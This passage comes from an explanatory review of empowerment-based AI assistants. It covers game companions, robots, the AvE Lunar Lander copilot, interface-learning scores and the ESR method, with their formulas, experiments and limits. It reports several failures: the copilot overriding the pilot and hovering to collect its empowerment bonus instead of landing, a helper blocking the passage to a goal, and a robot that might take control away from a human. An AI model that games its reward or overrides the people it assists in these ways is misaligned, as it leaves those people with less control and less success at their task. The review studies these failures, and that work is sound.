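The outcome variable for the player is defined by a sensor model, a rule that turns each state of the game into a reading. The player's reading contains their position, the direction they face, their health, whether the game is running, won or lost, and the identity and relative position of anything within two cells. The designers chose this list for the companion to use. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018), a follow-up on hostile characters in an extended version of the same game, explains that the program first computes the future states of the environment and then converts them into the more limited readings. The companion therefore needs the rules of the game, a starting state for the simulation, the player's available actions and the sensor model.

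Each item on the list affects the result. In an open room with nobody nearby, two actions can take the player to 13 cells but to 20 combinations of cell and direction, so including direction raises the player's empowerment from 3.70 to 4.32 bits. The two-cell limit can lower empowerment, because effects out of range at the end of the horizon add nothing. This follows the founders' treatment of the neuron whose firing nobody perceives, and it would stop the companion from giving the player control over something hidden in a distant cabinet.

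The reading belongs to the player's character, though, not to the person holding the controls. That person looks at a screen, which may show more than the character's surroundings, and may overlook things on it. Guckelsberger and colleagues had a technical reason for making the player's and companion's readings cover different things. The 2018 follow-up calls the separation "crucial to avoid overlap between empowerment types". If both characters sensed everything, the player's empowerment would be the same quantity as the player's influence on the companion's reading. The limits on the player's senses therefore helped keep the formula's terms distinct, and setting them did not require studying any players.

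The earlier paper on creative software comes closer to what a real person perceives. Guckelsberger and colleagues consider a drawing program in which human and software take turns on a virtual canvas. They suggest that the canvas can stand in for the human's perceptions and actions, whereas a robot that plays the marimba with a pianist has no such access to its partner's hearing. The program could challenge the artist by displaying the canvas in grey while keeping the colours in memory. If sixteen colours appeared as four shades of grey, the artist's choice of colour would carry four bits of information in the program's memory but only two on the screen. The program has access to this difference because it produced it, but it would have no information about a difference that arose in the artist's eyes, such as colour blindness.

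### A robot in place of Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, carried the idea over to robots that share a space with people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to keep humans from harm, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Robots have trouble with words such as "harm", so Salge and Polani proposed three capacities that would produce roughly similar behaviour without any language. Writing $A^h$ and $S^h$ for the human's actions and later sensor reading, and $A^r$ and $S^r$ for the robot's, they are

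$$\max_{p(a^h)} I(A^h;S^h),\qquad \max_{p(a^h)} I(A^h;S^r),\qquad \max_{p(a^r)} I(A^r;S^r).$$

Salge and Polani match human empowerment to the law against harm, and the robot's own empowerment to the law of self-preservation. They replace the law of obedience with human-to-robot transfer empowerment, which is the human's influence on what the robot senses. This is the opposite direction from the companion's transfer term. They prefer it because two agents cannot both have full control of the same variable, so a robot that maximized its influence on what the human senses would have a reason to take control away from the human. A robot can also raise human-to-robot transfer empowerment by responding to people reliably, which would let them learn to direct it with their movements.

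The second capacity measures the human's control over the assistant's observables, whether or not the human perceives the result. It is the same quantity as $C_X$, and human empowerment is $C_Y$ as long as $S^h$ is what the human actually senses. Salge and Polani point out that the two measures are identical if human and robot both sense the whole environment. They keep them separate because they expect a bit of human empowerment to be worth more than a bit of transfer empowerment.

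They give no numerical weights. They argue that a strict ranking would leave the robot maximizing human empowerment alone, since it can nearly always increase it slightly. A weighted sum would work, but they know of no trade-off that isn't arbitrary. They conjecture that a robot with a good model and a long enough horizon would need only human empowerment, because a broken or unresponsive robot cannot help anyone later.

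Their simulations place a human and a robot on a flat surface with obstacles. In one, a laser stops the human from passing but doesn't harm the robot, which can block the beam with its body. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, which lets the human pass, and lowest when the robot stands so close that it obstructs the human. Blocking the laser raises human empowerment only while the human is near it. When the robot is far from the human, its exact position doesn't affect human empowerment.

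Two more simulations concern the human's influence on the robot. In the first, a safety mechanism shuts the robot down whenever the human comes too close. This lets the human stop the robot by approaching it, so transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the human, at the shutdown distance. In the second, the robot copies the human's movements whenever it has a clear line of sight, and transfer empowerment is high wherever the robot can see the human without being close enough to be shut down. Salge and Polani present these results mainly as maps of empowerment for each position of the robot, and use the maps to infer where an empowerment-maximizing robot would go.

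### Seeing through the eyes of the human

In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), a press text about this work, Polani said the team wanted the robot to "see the world through the eyes of the human". In the simulations, the human and the robot each sense only their own position.

| | Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2016 | Salge and Polani, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Human's empowerment | player's actions → player's modelled reading | human's actions → human's position |
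| Assistant's own empowerment | companion's actions → companion's modelled reading | robot's actions → robot's position |
| Transfer empowerment | companion's actions → player's modelled reading | human's actions → robot's position |
| Weights, from top to bottom | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | none fixed |

Human empowerment in the 2017 simulations is therefore freedom of movement. That is reasonable to protect, and it gives the right answer for the laser, which only restricts movement. But the measure leaves out anything else the human might see or feel, just as the wheelchair assistant's measure left out the warmth at the thermostat. If the robot blocked the beam and also hid a screen that the person controls, hiding the screen would not change its estimate of their empowerment.

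Salge and Polani discuss this limitation. They call the choice of sensors a less obvious parameter of a method that otherwise has very few, and write that an agent with position sensors "will only care about mobility", while one with vision might also prefer places that offer different views. They say the choice of sensors for the human makes a big difference to which abilities the robot will protect, and suggest that a designer might select those "associated with capabilities worth preserving". This standard differs from the one in Polani's remark because it looks for the variables the human values rather than the human's percepts.

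Salge and Polani acknowledge that the robot has to recognise the human in its surroundings, predict the effects of actions, and model what the human can do and how the human perceives the world. They say this is not trivial, but expect "strongly abstracted" models of human perception and action to be enough to apply the principle in many situations. They don't say how to check whether an abstraction leaves out something that matters to the person.

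Salge and Polani mainly discuss model errors in terms of uncertainty. If a robot learns how the world responds to actions, its predictions will at first be vague, and vague predictions lower its estimate of empowerment just as real randomness does. An assistant can therefore mistake its own ignorance for the human's lack of control. For example, if a light switch is perfectly reliable but the robot's model gives it an 11% chance of producing the wrong result, the person has one bit of empowerment over the lamp, but the robot calculates only half a bit. It may then steer the person towards something it can predict better. Salge and Polani expect robots motivated by empowerment to avoid complex and unfamiliar situations at first, including other agents, and suggest that such robots would need an organised period of socialisation.

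A model can also be wrong without being uncertain. A robot that is certain a person perceives only their own position will not lower its estimate of that person's empowerment to account for the sights and sounds it leaves out. More experience of how people move would improve its predictions of position but would not correct this omission.

### How far the tests reach

The dungeon scenarios show that a fixed formula can make one character defend, follow and make way for another without separate instructions for each behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the formula produces help in general, because the designers built each scenario around one of these three duties and adjusted the method when the companion misbehaved. A later master's thesis at Aalto University, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, tested the principle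 on a larger scale, with 39,240 runs of a game with varying rules on 120 maps. A planning algorithm took the role of the player. The setting meant to hinder the player lowered the player's score compared with a character that acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge.

One game with an artificial player is not enough evidence to establish the asymmetry, but it is plausible. Taking away most of a player's options hurts almost any goal, while adding options helps only if some of them serve the player's goal. Guckelsberger and colleagues assumed in 2016 that the player's goals would influence the companion's behaviour through the player's empowerment. But the formula includes only what the player can do and sense, so it would give the same value for two players in the same position who wanted opposite things.

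No person took part in the 2016 or 2017 experiments. Guckelsberger and colleagues left the experience of human players to future work, and Salge told Quanta Magazine that the main obstacle to using real robots was the amount of computation needed to calculate empowerment far ahead in a rich environment. Faster computation would not have revealed an error in the companion's model of the player's senses. The simulations could not reveal one either, because a simulated player perceives only the reading that the designers assign to it, so the model was correct by construction.

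## Locations, final positions and interface signals as stand-ins (2020–2022)

In *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained a copilot to help players land a simulated spacecraft in a computer game. As far as they knew, it was the first empowerment-based assistant that real people used successfully. Polani, a co-author and one of the founders of empowerment research, had kept the human's sensor in the formula in his 2017 work with Salge. *AvE* replaces the sensor with the final state of the environment, and its experiments use only parts of that state.

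Two later papers used other stand-ins. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) rewarded a helper for the number or variety of states another agent could reach. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) rewarded an interface for the mutual information between a user's commands and the changes in the environment.

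| Method | Actions | Outcome variable | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, grid | sampled moves | final cells of the human and the blocks | logarithm of a count |
| Du and colleagues, spacecraft | random thruster settings | final position of the craft | variance |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | the other agent's usual behaviour | state some steps later, or the next action itself | count or entropy |
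| Reddy and colleagues | the user's actual commands | state before and after the command | mutual information |

None of the quantities in the last column is a channel capacity in general. These methods therefore replace both the variable and the quantity, and either substitution can mislead the assistant.

### Doors and blocks

Assistants usually try to work out a person's goal from what the person does. This fails if people don't act as the assistant's model expects, or if the list of candidate goals leaves out the real one. Du and colleagues avoid the list. They train the assistant by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and they set the reward to

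$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathfrak E_{\text{human}}.$$

The first term covers whatever does not depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The second is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight. A robot that meets a person in a blocked hallway is meant to clear a path instead of carrying the person through.

In one example, a robot operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same location. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal may open B when the person wants C. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens B and C, since opening A and D would not let the person reach anywhere new.

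That last step depends on counting only where the person ends up. With B and C open, the person can stay or go to one of two places, which gives $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits, and opening D doesn't change this. If the route also matters, perhaps because D's corridor has no stairs or passes a friend's office, opening D adds a fourth outcome and raises the total to two bits. Even door A may be worth opening for someone who wants to talk through it.

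The choice of variable can also change which doors the robot opens. Suppose it can open only two. Counted by location, opening B and C gives three outcomes, while opening C and D gives two. But suppose a person sees no difference between B's room and the room they are in, and cares whether they reach the other room through C or D. For them, opening B and C gives two outcomes, while opening C and D gives three. This is an example of the reversal result for options that do not contain each other.

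The first experiment put a simulated person on a grid with blocks too heavy for them to move. The person headed straight for a goal cell. The assistant could move blocks to adjacent free cells, and it observed the person and the blocks but not the goal. To estimate the person's empowerment, it sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final states of the person and the blocks.

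Du and colleagues do not say whether the blocks could move during those trajectories. If the blocks could not move, they add nothing to the count, and it measures only the person's freedom of movement, as in Salge and Polani's simulations. If the trajectories include the assistant's own pushes, changes that the assistant made count toward the person's empowerment. A person walled in on every side has only one possible final cell, which gives zero bits. But if the blocks could end up in 16 arrangements while the person stayed trapped, the result would be four bits.

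They ran 100 trials with random goals for each of two starting positions. The person started trapped either in a corner by two blocks or in the centre by four. A trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the mean number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| infers the goal, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
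| infers the goal, two candidates, one correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| infers the goal, two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| raises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| raises variance instead | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant mistakenly moved a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so the block stayed until time ran out. An assistant that raises empowerment would move the block away, because the block restricts the person. This assistant needs more steps on average, partly because it does not know which way the person wants to go. The comparison of step counts also favors goal inference, because its figure of 2.27 covers only the half of the trials that succeeded.

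The test shows that an assistant can help without a list of goals, but it provides little evidence about which variable to use, because the simulated person valued only location, specifically being in a particular cell. Harder versions of the task also revealed a weakness in the estimate. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) found that with more blocks on the grid, AvE did worse than an assistant acting at random.

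*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot assistant that still infers its user's goal. In its study, 11 of 12 participants ranked this assistant above the alternatives, which included operating the robot directly. Some said one of the other assistants "often resisted their inputs". The gridworld failures therefore show the weakness of one inference method, in which a wrong guess stopped the person from giving further evidence.

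### A copilot for Lunar Lander

Du and colleagues' study with people used shared autonomy, in which a human and an assistant control one device together. Participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags using a main thruster and two side thrusters. The game is hard because the craft moves fast and the controls are crude. The assistant, or copilot, receives the player's command and can replace it with another of the six possible thruster settings.

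Only the player sees the flags. The copilot receives the craft's position, velocity, tilt, rotation speed and ground contact, along with the player's last 20 commands. Its reward combines a term for landing at the right site with the weighted bonus for empowerment, so it can learn to guess the site from the commands. One reviewer, whose comments appear on the *AvE* page of NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, noted that this makes the copilot a mixture of an assistant that pursues the player's goal and one that ignores it. Both copilots in the study could learn this, so comparing them still isolates the effect of the bonus.

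Computing a capacity would have taken too long while someone was playing, so Du and colleagues simulated ten sequences of random actions from each state and took the variance of the craft's final positions. This variance leaves out velocity and tilt, which determine whether a craft a metre above the ground is about to land or crash. It also leaves out where the flags are, although the difference between ending up between them and ending up beside them matters more to the player than the same distance elsewhere on the screen.

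The random actions also go straight to the simulated craft. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the human's and the copilot's empowerment are coupled, because both control the same lander. As they describe it, the bonus depends on the state of the craft, so a copilot that ignored the player would earn the same bonus in the same state as one that obeyed. It therefore measures how controllable the craft is for whoever is controlling it, which need not be the player.

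### Variance is not a count of outcomes

Variance measures how far apart outcomes are, and mutual information measures how well they reveal the action. Suppose the craft has one horizontal coordinate and each action leads to a different position without noise. With two equally likely actions leading to −10 and 10, the mean is zero, so the variance is $10^2=100$, and the outcome carries one bit about the action. With four equally likely actions leading to 0, 1, 2 and 3, the variance is

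$$\tfrac14\left(1.5^2+0.5^2+0.5^2+1.5^2\right)=1.25,$$

and the outcome carries two bits. By variance, the first situation is 80 times better. By mutual information, it is worse.

Variance also depends on units. Measuring the same positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the variance by 10,000 but leaves the mutual information unchanged, because relabelling the outcomes does not change how easily they can be told apart. Rescaling every coordinate equally preserves the ranking of states by variance but changes the size of the bonus relative to the reward for landing, so the weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ is meaningful only when the units are specified.

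If the outcome combines different kinds of variable, the ranking of states can change with the units. Suppose one state lets the craft spread over positions with a variance of 1 square metre and no variation in tilt, and another lets it spread over tilts with a variance of 4 square degrees and no variation in position. Adding the two variances gives the second state the higher score. If one measures tilt in radians, 4 square degrees become about 0.0012 square radians, and the first state scores higher. Adding velocity and tilt to the copilot's measure would have meant choosing how many metres to treat as equal to one degree. Another reviewer on the NeurIPS page asked for an explanation of how the description of the state affects the measure, and Du and colleagues left a rigorous study of its properties to future work.

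The algorithm as printed has a further oddity. It flattens the list of final states before taking the variance, which puts horizontal and vertical coordinates into a single list of numbers. For final positions with horizontal coordinates $x$ and heights $y$, this gives

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(y)\big)+\tfrac14(\bar x-\bar y)^2,$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the means. The last term has nothing to do with control. If every sequence of actions ended at $x=0$, $y=1$, the player would have no influence at all, yet the formula would give 0.25. A craft over the middle of the screen could raise this term simply by being higher up. Whether this affected the experiment depends on whether the program follows the printed algorithm, as Du and colleagues present it.

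Finally, noise can raise the variance without giving the person any control. If gusts of wind scatter the craft regardless of what anyone does, the variance is high but the mutual information is zero. A reviewer gave the example of an assistant steering a wheelchair across a road. At a pedestrian crossing, the person almost certainly reaches the other side. An assistant that maximizes variance may prefer to cross elsewhere because more outcomes are possible there. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes weak noise of the same strength everywhere, which is reasonable for a computer game but not for traffic.

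They had some grounds for using the variance anyway. On a simulated pendulum, where the pattern of empowerment was already known, the variance, like empowerment, peaked in the upright position and was low in states with little energy. In the gridworld, it led to the goal almost as often as the count did, though in more steps. In both environments, states with more distinct outcomes also have outcomes that lie further apart.

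### What the 20 players reported

Before involving people, Du and colleagues tested the copilot with deliberately flawed artificial pilots. Adding the bonus raised successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7% for a pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time, and from 2.8% to 10.8% for one that moved only sideways. It made little difference to a pilot that tended to repeat its last action (38.4% without, 37.3% with). Landings also rose from 5.9% to 9.7% for a pilot that gave no commands, so at least some of the gain came from better flying and not from a better response to commands.

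After 25 practice games, twenty people aged 21 to 49 then each played 50 games with a copilot trained with the bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They did not know how the copilots differed, and the order of the copilots varied between players. Both copilots had already trained for 500 games with the artificial pilot that repeats itself, and they kept learning during play. On average, players succeeded in 33% of games with the copilot trained with the bonus and 17% with the other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

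The survey used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without bonus | With bonus | p, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the lander's movement | 3.6 | 4.7 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls from me | 5.35 | 4.5 | 0.371 |
| The copilot's actions made parts of the task easier | 5.55 | 6.4 | 0.007 |

The correction is needed because asking many questions makes a chance difference more likely. The difference in felt control had a p-value of 0.025 before the correction, which would usually count as significant, but afterwards only the statement about parts of the task becoming easier passed the usual threshold. With only 20 people, it is unclear whether players felt more in control, and the average of 4.5 on the second statement means that many still felt overridden.

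Players' comments suggest that the copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft but left them less control of the side thrusters. Most could use the extra stability to steer towards the flags. They may have gained influence over where the craft ended up while losing influence over what it did next, but the survey did not distinguish between the two.

Landing rates are also not enough to measure empowerment, because a copilot can make someone much more successful at a task while doing most of it for them. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) reports a later Lunar Lander study in which eight people landed successfully 14% of the time alone and 68.2% of the time with a copilot, but with less autonomy. They preferred another form of assistance because it was easier to use, more controllable and more respectful of their autonomy.

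### Why the copilot hovered

When Du and colleagues gave the bonus a large weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, keeping the craft stable but preventing it from landing. They attribute this failure to prioritizing stability too much. They had searched weights from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best.

Over-weighting is part of the cause, since the same measure with a small weight nearly doubled the success rate. Suppose a landing earns a reward of 100 once, and each step in the air earns 2 more units of the empowerment measure than a step on the ground. With 500 steps left and no discounting, hovering earns $2\times500\times c_{\text{emp}}$ more empowerment reward than landing at once. The copilot therefore earns more in total by hovering if the weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ exceeds 0.1. Measuring distances in units half as long would quadruple the variance and lower this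 limit to 0.025, without any change to the game or the player.

A craft in the air can end up in more positions than one on the ground. A NeurIPS reviewer argued that the empowerment bonus therefore works against landing even near the site, where more of the simulated flights end in the same place. With a small weight on the bonus, this pressure remains, but the reward for landing outweighs it.

A better outcome variable would not have removed the incentive to postpone landing either. If the variable recorded only whether the craft ended up between the flags, a player still in the air and able to land inside or outside them would have one bit of control over the outcome, and none after landing. An assistant rewarded at every step for the player's control would therefore still gain by delaying the landing. It would have to hover within reach of the flags, instead of favouring any place with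 room to drift. This copilot could not have used such a variable, because it did not know where the flags were.

The copilot thus hovered because the weight was too large and the measure rewarded keeping a choice open but not making it. Using positions as the variable probably affected how the copilot hovered more than whether it did. The experiments cannot confirm this, because Du and colleagues varied the weight but always counted positions.

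### Commands and the changes around them

Reddy and colleagues instead studied interfaces that translate a person's signals into actions, such as eye movements that control a robot arm or a brain implant that controls a cursor. Designers may not know in advance which translation will feel natural, or what the person wants to do. Raising the person's influence is not enough. If the keys of a keyboard are scrambled, the typist has as much influence as before, because each key still produces one letter, but typing becomes much harder.

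They therefore score the interface by how predictably people use it as well. Write $x_t$ for the user's command, such as a webcam image of their eyes, $s_t$ for the state of the environment when they give it, and $s_{t+1}$ for the next state. The score is

$$I(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+1})) = I(s_t;x_t)+I(x_t;s_{t+1}\,|\,s_t).$$

The first term is how much the command depends on the current state. It is high if the user gives a wide range of commands overall but a predictable one in each situation. Reddy and colleagues assume that confusing interfaces make people's commands noisier, in which case this term favours intuitive interfaces. The second term is how much the command influences the next state, and resembles one-step empowerment without the maximization.

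The first term also gives some information about the user's perception, unlike the measures of Du and colleagues. A user's command can depend on the state only if they perceive it, perceive something related to it or remember how they brought it about. If memory plays no part, the data-processing inequality makes $I(s_t;x_t)$ a lower bound on how much the user perceives of the recorded state. A variable that the interface records but the user can't see will contribute little. The bound is loose because people perceive many things they don't act on, and the score doesn't test whether the user perceives the next state. *LIMIT* (2023) uses a similar term for interfaces that have information the user lacks. Its method chooses signals so that people's actions come to depend on that information. In one of its tests, 37 people searched online for a missing phone with the help of such signals.

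But the sum can stay high even when the player has no control. Suppose a craft drifts left or right equally often and the player always presses the opposite key. The key then carries one bit about the drift, so the first term is one bit. Two keys cannot carry more than one bit, so the second term must be zero, and the score is one bit whether or not the keyboard is connected. Reddy and colleagues would expect a player with a disconnected keyboard to start pressing keys at random, which would lower the score. Their method depends on that reaction, because a player who kept pressing the opposite key would give the broken interface the maximum score.

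They compared the score with users' success in more than 540,000 recorded time steps from four earlier projects, in which people typed by eye gaze, moved a simulated robot arm to a light switch or a bottle, and played Lunar Lander in two separate studies. The score predicted how well users did in four of these five domains. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.43. When results were averaged over participants, the interface with the highest score was also the most successful in every domain, although each domain had only a few conditions to compare.

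The recorded state had 142 or 151 variables for the robot arm, but it consisted only of the button the interface pressed in the typing task and the craft's horizontal position in both sets of Lunar Lander data. None of these choices came from a study of what users were watching. In discussing future work, Reddy and colleagues mention the opposite gap, in which the user can look around but the interface has no camera, and suggest learning from the commands alone in such cases.

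Data from one Lunar Lander copilot initially gave a strong negative correlation. Reddy, Dragan and Levine had built this copilot in 2018, and Du and colleagues based theirs on its design. It prevents crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, so the commands are poor predictors of the next state, but the player keeps flying and has more influence over later states. When Reddy and colleagues replaced the next state with the state up to 1,000 steps later, the correlation became positive. The same assistance therefore reduces the player's immediate control but increases their control later, as the comments in the AvE study suggest.

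They used the long horizon for the bottle task too. They had chosen that horizon for the Lunar Lander data after comparing the scores with players' actual success, so the average correlation is somewhat more favorable than someone without that information could expect. They say the method's main limitation is that a designer has to know whether users want to control what happens next or what happens by the end.

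The team also used the score to train interfaces from scratch. Twelve people steered a cursor to a target while the interface rotated their mouse movements by some angle. Every angle gives the user the same influence in principle, so a measure of capacity would be the same for all of them. Maximizing the score usually led to no rotation or to a rotation of 180 degrees, which people found easier to use than 90. Users reached their targets faster than with random angles. They also agreed more strongly that the system improved over time (5.83 against 3.33 out of 7), but their ratings of feeling in control did not differ significantly (4.92 against 4.08). The first author also trained an interface to play Lunar Lander with hand gestures, and after 200 games could usually avoid crashing and sometimes land.

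### Counting what another agent can reach

Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that learns only by watching. Computing another agent's empowerment requires knowing its possible actions and simulating what each would do. Watching shows only what the agent, which they call the leader, tends to do and what happens next. They propose three measures of the leader's choice in a state $s_t$:

$$DC=\big|\mathrm{range}(S_{t+n}|s_t)\big|,\qquad EC=H(S_{t+n}|s_t),\qquad IC=H(\pi_L(a|s_t)).$$

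Discrete choice, $DC$, is the number of states the leader may be in after $n$ steps. Entropic choice, $EC$, is the uncertainty about which of them it will be in, so states it rarely visits count for less. Immediate choice, $IC$, is the uncertainty about the leader's next action under the rule by which it acts, its policy $\pi_L$. Immediate choice equals one-step entropic choice if every action leads to a different state. In a deterministic world, entropic choice is the mutual information between the leader's actions and the later state, measured under the leader's usual behaviour rather than the best choice of actions.

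The state includes the helper's position, so a helper could raise entropic choice just by moving unpredictably. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by measuring the uncertainty that remains once the helper's actions are known. They suspect that AvE lacks such a correction and mixes the empowerment of both agents. The unanswered question about the moving blocks concerns the same problem.

They first tested the measures on a small grid. In one scenario, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that opened a door. In the other, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage that the helper could block. With a long horizon and enough weight on future choice, the helper opened the door and stayed out of the way. With a short horizon and much weight on the future, it blocked the entrance to the passage.

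This failure arose because the apple lay where the leader had few places to go, so a helper that looked only a little way ahead kept the leader away from it. The likely explanations for the hovering copilot don't apply here, because the helper had no other reward that choice could outweigh, and the leader wanted to reach a location, which the helper counted. When Franzmeyer and colleagues ran the published AvE program on the same grid at horizons from one to twelve steps, it opened the door only at two to five steps and left the passage free only at one or two. Only a horizon of two steps passed both tests, and the program's default of ten passed neither.

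For larger tests, they used immediate choice, which is easy to compute but does not measure outcomes. It is high when the leader is undecided. If a leader has five possible actions, picks the best one 97% of the time and otherwise picks equally among the other four, its immediate choice is about 0.25 bits. A leader that acts at random has $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits. A helper could therefore score well by leaving the leader with several equally poor actions, and score badly by putting what the leader wants directly in front of it.

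In the tests, a leader that was undecided was mostly also well placed. In one test, two agents could collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it. A leader with a cooperative partner had 55.3% of the maximum immediate choice, compared with 19.1% with a partner acting at random. A helper trained to raise immediate choice became almost as useful to the leader as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the helpers receiving a signal at every step instead of only when the leader was caught. The helpers were useful even though the leader could not see them.

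A last test did not involve locations. At every step, a helper received one unit each of three resources and could give them to two consumers, each of which used only two of the three. When the helper distributed resources randomly, consumers failed to get what they wanted in 33.6% of attempts. The failure rate was 8.1% with a helper that knew their preferences and between 7.1% and 8.2% with helpers that used the choice measures. These helpers did not need to know the preferences because the measures depend on the consumers' behaviour, and a resource that a consumer never uses adds nothing to the variety of states the consumer's actions produce.

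Every leader and consumer in these tests was a program. In the apple and tag experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed immediate choice directly from the leader's policy. A helper assisting a person would have to estimate it from the person's actions.

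## One shared state for human and assistant (2024–2026)

The assistants of 2020–2022 each measured human empowerment using a few chosen variables, such as the position of a spacecraft or a set of blocks. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which Vivek Myers and colleagues published in 2024, removes the need to choose these variables. Their assistant learns from recorded play how much a person's actions change the state of the whole environment. The method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), works in larger environments than AvE could. It also assumes that the human and the assistant observe the same state.

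### Counting the influence a person uses

Channel capacity measures what a person could do with the best possible choice of actions. Myers and colleagues drop the maximization and measure effective empowerment, the influence a person has under the behaviour they actually follow:

$$\mathcal E(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(A^H_t;\,S^+\,|\,S_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the human's and the robot's rules for choosing actions, $A^H_t$ is the human's action at time $t$, $S_t$ is the current state, and $S^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. The parameter $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead that later state tends to be, about ten steps on average at $\gamma=0.9$. Because the formula adds up the influence at every step, the assistant gains by leading the person to places where they will have influence later. A version that included only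 the current step did far worse.

The assistant can estimate effective empowerment from samples of what people do, without working out what they might do. Unlike capacity, though, effective empowerment depends on how often people choose each option. For a person standing before four open doors, capacity is two bits. If the person goes to the kitchen 97% of the time and to each other room 1% of the time, effective empowerment is about 0.24 bits. If they always go to the kitchen, it is zero.

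Myers and colleagues consider this an advantage because the assistant supports the states people try to reach rather than every state they could reach. This partly solves the sealed cabinet problem, since buttons that nobody presses add nothing to the score. But a person who always gets what they want scores zero. *Active Inference* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loves cheese and always goes for it, so its "actual" empowerment is always zero.

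An assistant that can't see a person's goal avoids this result because it can't predict the person's actions. It then measures something close to the goal itself. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves that if people pursue each goal by a fixed rule, all the information their actions add to the course of events is about which goal they have.

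### Learning the measure from recordings

Estimating mutual information directly would require the probability of every future state, which is impractical when the state is an image. Myers and colleagues train three neural networks instead, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers:

- $\phi(s,a^R,a^H)$ describes the current state together with the robot's and the human's actions.
- $\phi'(s,a^R)$ describes the same situation without the human's action.
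- $\psi(g)$ describes a possible later state $g$.

The training is contrastive, which means that the networks learn to tell true pairs from false ones. The program takes a batch of recorded moments and, for each, a state that followed it later in the same recording. It adjusts the networks so that the inner product of a moment and its own later state is high, while the inner product with other moments' later states is low. After enough training, the inner products approach

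$$\phi(s,a^R,a^H)^{\top}\psi(g)=\log\frac{P(g\,|\,s,a^R,a^H)}{C_1P(g)},\qquad \phi'(s,a^R)^{\top}\psi(g)=\log\frac{P(g\,|\,s,a^R)}{C_2P(g)},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Subtracting the second from the first cancels $P(g)$ and gives the assistant's reward:

$$r=\big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\big)^{\top}\psi(g)=\log\frac{P(g\,|\,s,a^R,a^H)}{P(g\,|\,s,a^R)}+\text{constant}.$$

The reward is high when knowing the human's action makes the later state much easier to predict. Suppose a person steps left or right equally often, and is later found on the side they chose 80% of the time. Ignoring the constant, the reward is $\log_2(0.8/0.5)\approx 0.68$ bits when they end up on that side and $\log_2(0.2/0.5)\approx -1.32$ bits when they don't. The average is $0.8\times0.68-0.2\times1.32\approx 0.28$ bits, which is the mutual information. If a wall makes both steps end in the same place,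 the reward is zero. The assistant learns to maximize this reward through reinforcement learning, and the networks keep training on the new recordings.

Including the robot's current action in both descriptions keeps the assistant from getting credit for pushing a block itself, a point that was unclear in AvE. Leaving the action out hurt performance most on grids with many blocks.

### Grids and kitchens

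The first test used AvE's grid of movable blocks. With two blocks, ESR reached about the same reward as AvE but learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR did clearly better than AvE.

The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The "human" was a program trained to imitate recorded play. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | ESR | Infers the human's reward | AvE | Acts at random |
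|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21%, 40% and 32% in the three kitchens. AvE did worse than random in all three, and in the cramped room it earned 7% of the random assistant's reward.

These results are good evidence that the contrastive estimate works where AvE's simulations fail, but they show little about which variables an assistant should count. Myers and colleagues did not test real people, and their simulated humans chose actions based on the same state that the assistant recorded, so what the human perceived could not differ from what the assistant recorded.

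### Where the human's perception drops out

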